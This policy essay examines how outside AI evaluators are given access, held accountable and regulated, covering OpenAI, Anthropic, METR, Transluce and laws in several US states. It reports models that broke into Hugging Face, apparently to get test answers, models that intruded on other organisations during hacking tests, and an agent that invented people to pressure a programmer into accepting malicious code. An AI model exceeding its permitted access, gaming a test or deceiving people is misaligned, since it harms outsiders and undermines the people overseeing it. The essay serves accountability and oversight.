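Transluce's promise to list its requests for access is more useful. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused to share particular training records can see which conclusion to doubt. The list also gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, because critics will ask why it refused. However, assessors may not request things they expect OpenAI to refuse,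 and they can't request a document they don't know exists.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes. As with SecureBio's short test of Astra, readers can use the completed form to judge how much weight to put on a clean result, but not to learn what the assessors would have found with more time or what a developer removed.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management will not be able to keep everything to itself. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. These channels could prevent a repeat of the failure in May to escalate the finding about agents communicating without permission.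 But Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to act or to explain itself publicly, so outsiders have to trust a committee that is part of OpenAI's own oversight system.

### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to really be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff were worried about. Von Arx thinks employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, which is difficult if OpenAI chooses whom the researchers can meet.

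Mother Jones objects that OpenAI controls much of what assessors can investigate and has given each of them different terms. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He agrees that the conditions fall short of Altman's pledge, but he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors and let them study important questions.

OpenAI replies that no standard yet exists for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

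OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, and a short pilot is a reasonable way to find out what works. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier. Anthropic had by then given METR much broader access, so broad access evidently didn't require a standard.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI, by contrast, can talk freely only to people on an approved list.

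METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR (2026) had already assessed Anthropic's redactions to its Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March, considering how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with its reasons.

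Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Evaluators at the third level have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

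SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights. That decision depends on Anthropic's opinion of the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be polite, much as the planned second assessment does for Transluce. SecureBio's publication terms are worse than Transluce's at OpenAI, where Transluce has editorial control over its report.

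OpenAI and Anthropic both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, NDTV reports, but a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic became more open as it negotiated with METR. METR could probably bargain harder than most evaluators because it is well funded and well known, and Anthropic needed a credible partner. A smaller evaluator might have had to accept whatever the developer offered.

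It is also unclear how Anthropic applies its rules on independence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. METR meets the funding condition by refusing payment. But Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will also be an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion, either each or in total, in this area over five years. Perhaps the funding condition doesn't apply to commercial firms, or perhaps Anthropic doesn't count payment for an assessment as funding.

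Six people may be too few to review all the internal documents. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with these documents and will leave some unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams with decades of practice. Better access could therefore give readers a false sense of security if they assume that METR has looked at everything it was allowed to see.

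### A first test of redactions at Anthropic

METR does not seem to have published a report under the embedded terms by late November 2026. Its 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research came from a separate project, as McCandlish explained in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced. That report still shows how much redactions can matter when an evaluator has deep access.

METR worked on that report from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased results and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

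METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. This conclusion is especially hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even with METR's caveat, readers can't tell whether METR had strong evidence that progress would continue or little evidence either way.

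The embedded terms might have allowed METR to publish more of this, because details that might help other developers speed up don't obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. But that depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture" and whether it also withholds other categories of information. If METR's first embedded report has similar gaps, METR's right to challenge them publicly will matter more than having a desk and laptop at the company.

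### Who answers for a wrong conclusion

Transluce's published terms include no penalty for a wrong conclusion, and public accounts of the other agreements, including METR's with Anthropic, don't mention one either. Assessors who miss a danger could still lose their reputation, but limits on publication make this less likely, because the public may never learn that an assessor examined an internal model and misjudged it. An assessor who has listed every limit on their access can also blame those limits for the mistake, often fairly.

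Secrecy therefore raises the warning threshold in the same way as weak tracing. Suppose an assessor loses 1 point for a false alarm, 9 for a missed danger that becomes public, and another 1 in future access for any warning. The assessor's threshold for warning is then a 20% probability of danger if every missed danger becomes public, but 50% if only one in three does.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could partly correct this without publishing secrets. It will receive Transluce's full findings, so it could compare them with later incidents and record which judgements were right, though this isn't part of Transluce's published terms.

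## Safety tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

Embedded assessors may never have to answer for a wrong conclusion. Evaluators can also run a test so badly that it harms outsiders. This happened several times in 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability.

Evaluators can run a test badly or draw the wrong conclusion about risk, and either error can occur without the other. A test that harms an outsider may still measure a model's skill accurately, while evaluators who run a test safely may still wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Errors in running a test should be easier to punish, because they have a victim and a date, and the test's records usually show which model did what.

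### Three sets of tests

OpenAI set up the first test itself and reduced its models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken in, apparently to get the answers to the test. The models were active inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets.

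Irregular, an Israeli firm with about 35 employees, set up the second group of tests. It builds simulated networks in which developers can test their models' hacking abilities. These tests had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations. In the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in another their malicious software ran on 15 outside systems. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's model got into three companies' systems.

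The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the third set and deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the programmer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the test put outsiders at risk.

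| Models tested | Who set up the test | When the models acted | When the evaluator or developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9–13 July | By 21 July | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's | Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | Irregular | May | Late July | 4 August for OpenAI, the same week for Meta, 18 September for Google |
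| Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Responsibility for the intrusions was easy to trace once Anthropic searched its records, but it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later acknowledged that, before the search, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts.

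Random sampling is a poor way to find rare accidents. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. Reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading around 55,000. Random backchecks worked in Gujarat because false readings were common there. An evaluator who wants to catch accidents like these has to search every record, preferably while the test is running.

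### What followed for the evaluators

Irregular blamed "human oversight" in its 14 August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had named a fictional target company without noticing that the name matched a real website. Irregular also said that it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a human error and time pressure for the incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. If time pressure contributed, developers who want results just before a launch probably share some of the responsibility.

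Irregular says all four developers disclosed the same underlying issue. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (The Blaze, 2026) points out that the firm does not say how many attacks there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of "marketing spin" that made several compromises sound like one. Irregular's description may be accurate, since one fault can have several victims, but a single fault makes an evaluator look much more careful than several break-ins do.

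No lawsuit, fine, compensation payment or cancelled contract involving Irregular seems to be public. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular, and calls it one of the few specialised suppliers of such tests. Having few competitors may have protected it. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular and its three publicly known clients whether any victims were considering legal action and whether police had been in touch, but none of them answered.

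It is also not public how Irregular's contracts divide responsibility. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. This is a good approach to preventing another accident, but it doesn't settle who should compensate a victim. In September Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking, for the second time, who at either company was responsible for checking the network logs.

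The clearest penalty fell on evaluators as a group. Anthropic paused all external hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter conditions by the end of August. Evaluators who had done nothing wrong presumably lost work too. A shared penalty gives evaluators a reason to care about each other's standards, but it also means being careful protects an evaluator less than it should.

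Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly supported AISI, telling The Indian Express that finding and sharing new behaviour like this was exactly what the institute was for. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until American labs had tested them. There is no public sign that AISI's accident prompted the request. Narayan later said that the government had worked with the White House to keep AISI's access.

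According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate and then paused some of its training for two weeks, while Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks.

### California's lawsuit and the federal probe

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Bonta also claimed that the company misled the public about its testing (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

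OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what counts as a violation, and misleading statements could bring much larger penalties than incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, about the price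 of a limited audit. If it instead counted one misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

The claim that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous gives developers an incentive to soften their warnings. If a developer warns early about a model and then fails to contain it, the warning is evidence that the developer understood the risk. There is no public evidence that lawyers have softened a warning for this reason, but I expect them to consider it.

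The suit could also affect how hard developers look for old accidents. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. Suppose an evaluator would lose 5 units by finding and reporting an old break-in, and someone else has a one in five chance of discovering it if the evaluator doesn't look. A self-interested evaluator will search only if the penalty for a break-in that others discover is above 25 units. Punishing every accident equally would therefore discourage searching, while a much lighter penalty for self-reported accidents would encourage it.

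Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is not quite true of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim announced first, but it seems right about Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic searched its records without a legal order, so fear of penalties is not the only incentive.

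An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

### Which error carries more legal risk

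After a badly run test, a victim can point to a particular intrusion and the test that caused it. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* lists several possible grounds for legal action, including breach of a website's terms, unauthorised access to computers, and misrepresentation to people an agent deceived. GitHub, the code-hosting site the agents used in AISI's test, confirmed that they had violated its terms.

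Someone harmed after a wrong reassurance would probably have a harder case, because they would need to show that a competent evaluator would have seen the danger and that the developer would have acted on a warning. Lahav's remarks in November illustrate the difference. He had to explain Irregular's configuration error in public, but he also said that the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was "very close to zero", and nobody would be left to hold him accountable for that judgement if extinction happened.

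Outside evaluators therefore probably face more legal exposure for a badly run test than for a wrong reassurance. This is an inference from the kinds of legal claim available, since there seems to be no public lawsuit against an outside AI evaluator over either error. California is suing a developer that ran its own test. The state's complaint leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants, but nothing indicates that any of them is an evaluator.

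Some errors of conduct begin as errors of judgement. Irregular left internet access on by accident, but AISI had decided that the risk was acceptable, and now says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An evaluator who underestimates a model is more likely to contain it badly, and an accident can then expose a misjudgement that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

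### Safer tests that may reveal less

Evaluators and developers have made their tests more restrictive. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and will consider exceptions only if it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. AISI requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it routinely. Irregular objects that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can be unrealistic. Lahav and AISI still favour controlled access for some tests.

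Several of the new precautions should cause little or no loss of information. Checking that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one makes a test safer without making it easier. Confirming that a task has a permitted solution probably makes the result more informative, because a model can't show its skill on an impossible task. Evaluators who monitor a test as it runs can stop an attack before it succeeds. NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre, argued after the incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own.

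Removing internet access is more likely to involve a trade-off. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. Sealed tests miss 40 of the dangerous models, while realistic tests miss 20 but cause 10 accidents. Suppose also that the evaluators lose 9 units from each accident but expect to lose only 1 from each missed danger, because few people will trace it to them. For the evaluators, realistic tests then prevent 20 units of expected losses but add 90. They would prefer realistic tests only if they expected to lose more than 4.5 units from each missed danger. Society should prefer realistic tests if a missed danger does more than half as much harm as an accident.

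These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much information evaluators lose by sealing their tests. But the accidents suggest that they could lose a lot. AISI had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

Anthropic has since added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution. Staging an accident in this way is probably the best way to get some of the same information without endangering outsiders. It will work less well if models can tell it is staged.

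## Laws that require, license or register AI auditors

The accidents of 2026 led to a lawsuit against a developer, but apparently none against an outside evaluator. That year Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire auditors, and California passed two that set conditions for working as an auditor. These laws have detailed rules on auditors' independence, but far fewer on what happens to an auditor who wrongly reassures the public.

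### The laws and their status in December 2026

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

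The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer had complied even though its model was dangerous. The framework might be weak, or staff might have followed it and still reached the wrong conclusion.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader duty for evaluators, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether they disagreed with the report's overall level of risk. This would commit evaluators to their own risk judgement, which others could later compare with what happened.

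California's two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, date from 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to carry out "covered" audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), government-approved private bodies that assess AI risks, but nobody has to hire one. California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits when legislators examined SB 813 in July, so the two laws may at first regulate a small market.

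*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, briefly describes two similar schemes. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers.

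The FRONTIER Act could affect Illinois too. The state lets developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own rules if it decides that the federal regime is at least as strict and includes independent audits.

Two other arrangements are voluntary: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) and the White House Accord of September 2026. Developers who sign the Code promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

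The table compares the terms. A dash marks a point that AI Frontiers' short descriptions of the Connecticut and federal schemes leave open.

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Penalty for a false or careless report | Legal benefit of a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | A financial interest in each other; pay that depends on the result | Fines for developers, apparently none for auditors | Evidence of compliance with the law |
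| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | Control by the developer; pay that depends on the result | Suspension or loss of designation | Relevant evidence if someone sues |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | None of its own |
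| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | – | – | Some help in court, but not full protection |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Not fixed, but some evaluators get free access | The evaluator must be independent | None in the code | None from the report itself, though following the code helps show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
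| White House Accord | Developer | Varies: METR takes no fee, while Anthropic will fund Accenture's work | None in law | None in law | None in law |

Under every scheme in the table, the developer normally chooses the evaluator. The EU comes closest to an exception, because its AI Act separately lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. None of the schemes assigns auditors at random, which is what the experimenters in Gujarat did.

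### What an auditor can lose

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither Levi and colleagues nor Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a penalty for auditors. Private citizens cannot sue under the law, although someone harmed by an AI system might still sue for ordinary negligence.

Even the developers' fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit might cost that much or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save roughly as much as it would pay in fines. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second offence would probably deter developers more than the first fine.

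California's AB 1405 puts more pressure on auditors. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. From 2029, an auditor who lost their registration could no longer sell covered audits in California, which could be a heavy penalty for a specialist firm.

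Under AB 1405, auditors are accountable mainly for how they work, an approach called process accountability. They must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, have the necessary expertise and use independent judgement. An auditor would probably break these rules by signing off on tests nobody had run, but not by reaching a wrong conclusion after meeting all the requirements. The usual weakness of this approach is that an audit file can look careful and still contain a bad judgement.

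The law requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. This requirement is less conspicuous than others in the law, but it may be among the most useful. If a disaster happened in the fifth year, investigators could see what the auditor had known. That should lead auditors to warn at a lower level of risk.

Auditors must also describe anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. Transluce made a similar promise at OpenAI, but in California this will be a legal duty for covered audits. AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, while Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

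CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The version that passed forbids them to seek or discuss such a job only while they are working on the audit. That closes the gap Bak-Coleman complained about, since job talks during a covered audit would now break the law. But an auditor who hopes to work for the company can still write a favorable report and apply the day after finishing it.

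Licensed accountants can satisfy many of AB 1405's rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. AI evaluators have no working disciplinary system like this. But accountants developed their standards mostly for company accounts, so following them may not show that the auditor understood the AI model.

### How a certificate can lower a developer's liability

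In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model at the time of the injury, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the victim produced enough evidence to rebut this.

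Victims normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the value of the presumption would depend on how much evidence a court required to overcome it. That evidence would often be inside the developer's systems, where victims would find it hard to get.

Legislators removed the presumption before SB 813 passed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that meets the state's chosen standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the victim can still argue that it was superficial.

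A stronger presumption can be worth far more than an audit costs. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $2 billion in damage. Victims would win half the time if the model had no certificate, but only a fifth of the time if it had one. The developer's expected liability is then

- without a certificate, 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $20 million a year;
- with a certificate, 0.02 × 0.2 × $2 billion = $8 million a year.

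The certificate saves the developer $12 million a year. If the audit costs $1 million, the developer would be willing to spend up to $11 million on the safeguards the certifier required. The idea appeals to people who care about safety mainly because it gives developers a financial reason to meet a standard that no law requires.

The same presumption weakens developers' incentive to do more than the certifier requires. Suppose an additional safeguard would cost $15 million a year and prevent the accident entirely. An uncertified developer would save $20 million in liability, so it would buy the safeguard. A certified developer would save only $8 million, so it would not. Whether certification makes AI safer therefore depends heavily on how strict the certifier's standard is, which depends on what certifiers gain by being strict.

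### The case for competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government chooses the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball has argued for a related system, which he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation and sponsored SB 813.

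Supporters point out that legislators and civil servants understand the most advanced AI systems less well than the companies that build them. Detailed safety rules would also go out of date quickly. SB 813 itself illustrates the problem, since it passed through at least three quite different forms before becoming law, and its designation procedures need not be ready until 2028. A private certifier could add a new test within weeks of an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Competition should also reward certifiers who find cheaper or better ways to check a system.

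An AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Developers may prefer an easy certificate to a rigorous one. The essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. It treats SB 813 as having failed, but only the version that protected developers from lawsuits did.

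Bans on pay that depends on the result do not fully answer this objection. They stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Letting developers choose their certifier can make certificates less reliable even if every certifier is honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Each certifier approves 10% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent. A developer whose model fails can try another certifier without disclosing the failure.

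| Certifiers a developer can try | Dangerous models that get a certificate | Safe models that get a certificate | Share of certified models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 19 | 891 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 41 | 900 | 4.4% |

If developers can approach five certifiers, the most that Connecticut's pilot allows, four times as many dangerous models get a certificate as when they can approach only one. The increase would be smaller if certifiers tended to make the same mistakes. A law could require developers to disclose every certifier they had approached, so that courts and the public would learn about refusals. The two California laws do not require this.

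Certifiers may also become more lenient to keep their clients. A certifier with n equally valuable clients loses 1/n of its business if a refusal drives one of them away. If it approves a model carelessly and the state then withdraws its licence, it loses all of it. A certifier that cared only about money would therefore refuse only if the chance of losing its licence was above 1/n. That threshold is 2% with 50 clients and 20% with five.

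This is a serious problem for AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. A certifier that specialised in them could depend on each client for a large share of its income. More clients would help, but perhaps less than the calculation implies. Arthur Andersen had many clients besides Enron, but a partner whose career depended on Enron's account still had a strong reason to keep Enron satisfied.

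Hadfield's version answers the worry about lenient certifiers in principle, because the government can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether a government could recognise a lenient certifier in time. It probably could for fraud or security breaches, which happen often enough to compare one certifier's clients with another's. Catastrophes are probably too rare for that comparison, so a certifier might sell easy certificates for years before anyone noticed. Competing certifiers seem more promising for frequent harms than for the rare ones that motivate many of these laws.

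### Overseeing auditors and grading their claims

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit to audit AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Government approval of its standards would give the new body legitimacy, but the body could revise them faster than a government agency could. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and specialist endorsements, so that a firm qualified to test computer security would not automatically be qualified to assess biological risks.

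They also want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These proposals address incentives that the 2026 laws largely leave in place. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from a larger audit market but would also be subject to the new oversight.

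The paper's most original proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to trust the company's statements, and it takes in risks from the company as a whole.
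- AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An audit's assurance level (AAL) limits what the auditor can honestly claim. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment, METR relied on the company's written answers and could not directly check its figures for computing power. Such evidence can support the claim that Anthropic's conclusion follows from the information it provided, but establishing that Anthropic hid nothing would require AAL-4, which is not yet feasible. METR's employee-level access in late 2026 may allow something closer to AAL-2.

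Stated levels would make the Illinois audits easier to interpret, because readers would know which kind of audit had been done. A developer there must give its auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. But one auditor might only read those documents, while another might also interview staff and search the company's records, and both could report that the developer had "substantially complied". The June 2026 version of SB 813 had a cruder distinction between minimum and advanced standards, but legislators dropped it.

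Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when an important one stops being true. An annual audit could otherwise mislead people for months. For example, Anthropic released two models and raised its own risk grade within about six weeks of grading the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low". An expiry rule matters even more if a certificate protects a developer in court, because the developer could otherwise rely on an audit of a model it had since changed.

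An auditor could blame a missed danger on a low assurance level, just as an embedded assessor can blame limited access. This would give auditors a reason to promise as little as possible. A government could counter this by buying only AI systems audited to a minimum assurance level. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public purchasing, with stricter requirements for uses such as defence and health.

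### Researchers who test without permission

Researchers who test a model without permission can face more legal risk than an auditor who wrongly reassures the public, even if all the researchers' findings are correct. If they break the developer's terms of use to test a safeguard, the developer could sue them or close their account, which may end the research.

Researchers take on legal risk by running the test, whatever it shows. If an unpaid researcher has a 5% chance of a $200,000 legal bill, the expected cost is $10,000, which they can avoid by studying something else. Few developers may ever sue, but the possibility is enough to discourage people who can't afford a lawyer. These researchers are valuable because the developer did not choose them and they have no client to lose.

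A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from legal or technical action if they follow certain rules. The EU's Code of Practice contains one of the more detailed versions. Developers who sign it must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to take such action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results.

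In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting weaknesses, but the developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The promise seems to apply mainly to evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so it may not protect an uninvited researcher.

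A developer can give up only its own right to sue. OpenAI could promise not to sue someone who tested its models, but it couldn't make that promise for Hugging Face or for the programmer whom an agent pressured during AISI's test. A company also can't stop a prosecutor from charging a tester with unauthorised access to a computer. Protection against prosecution would need a law, and that law should still let outsiders claim compensation if a test harms them.

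California's register should not add to the difficulties independent researchers face. AB 1405 applies to people who audit, on someone else's behalf, the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a student who tests a chatbot's safeguards for a thesis would not need to register.

### Protecting good-faith tests and punishing careless reassurance

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbours for both researchers and auditors, provided that the auditors follow established best practice. They add that the protection should not create a liability gap, in which nobody answers for harm. A law that protected all evaluation done in good faith could easily create such a gap, because an auditor who had barely looked at a model could claim the same protection as a researcher who had exposed a dangerous flaw.

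The law could protect people who test AI systems and publish what they find, but not people who offer reassurance without doing the work to support it. The following rules are one way to make this distinction.

| What the evaluator did | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Got around a safeguard using their own account, then told the developer | No lawsuit and no ban |
| Broke into an outsider's computer during a test | Compensation for the victim, with a lower fine if the evaluator reported it promptly |
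| Gave an honest warning that proved wrong | No penalty, but the warning stays on a public record |
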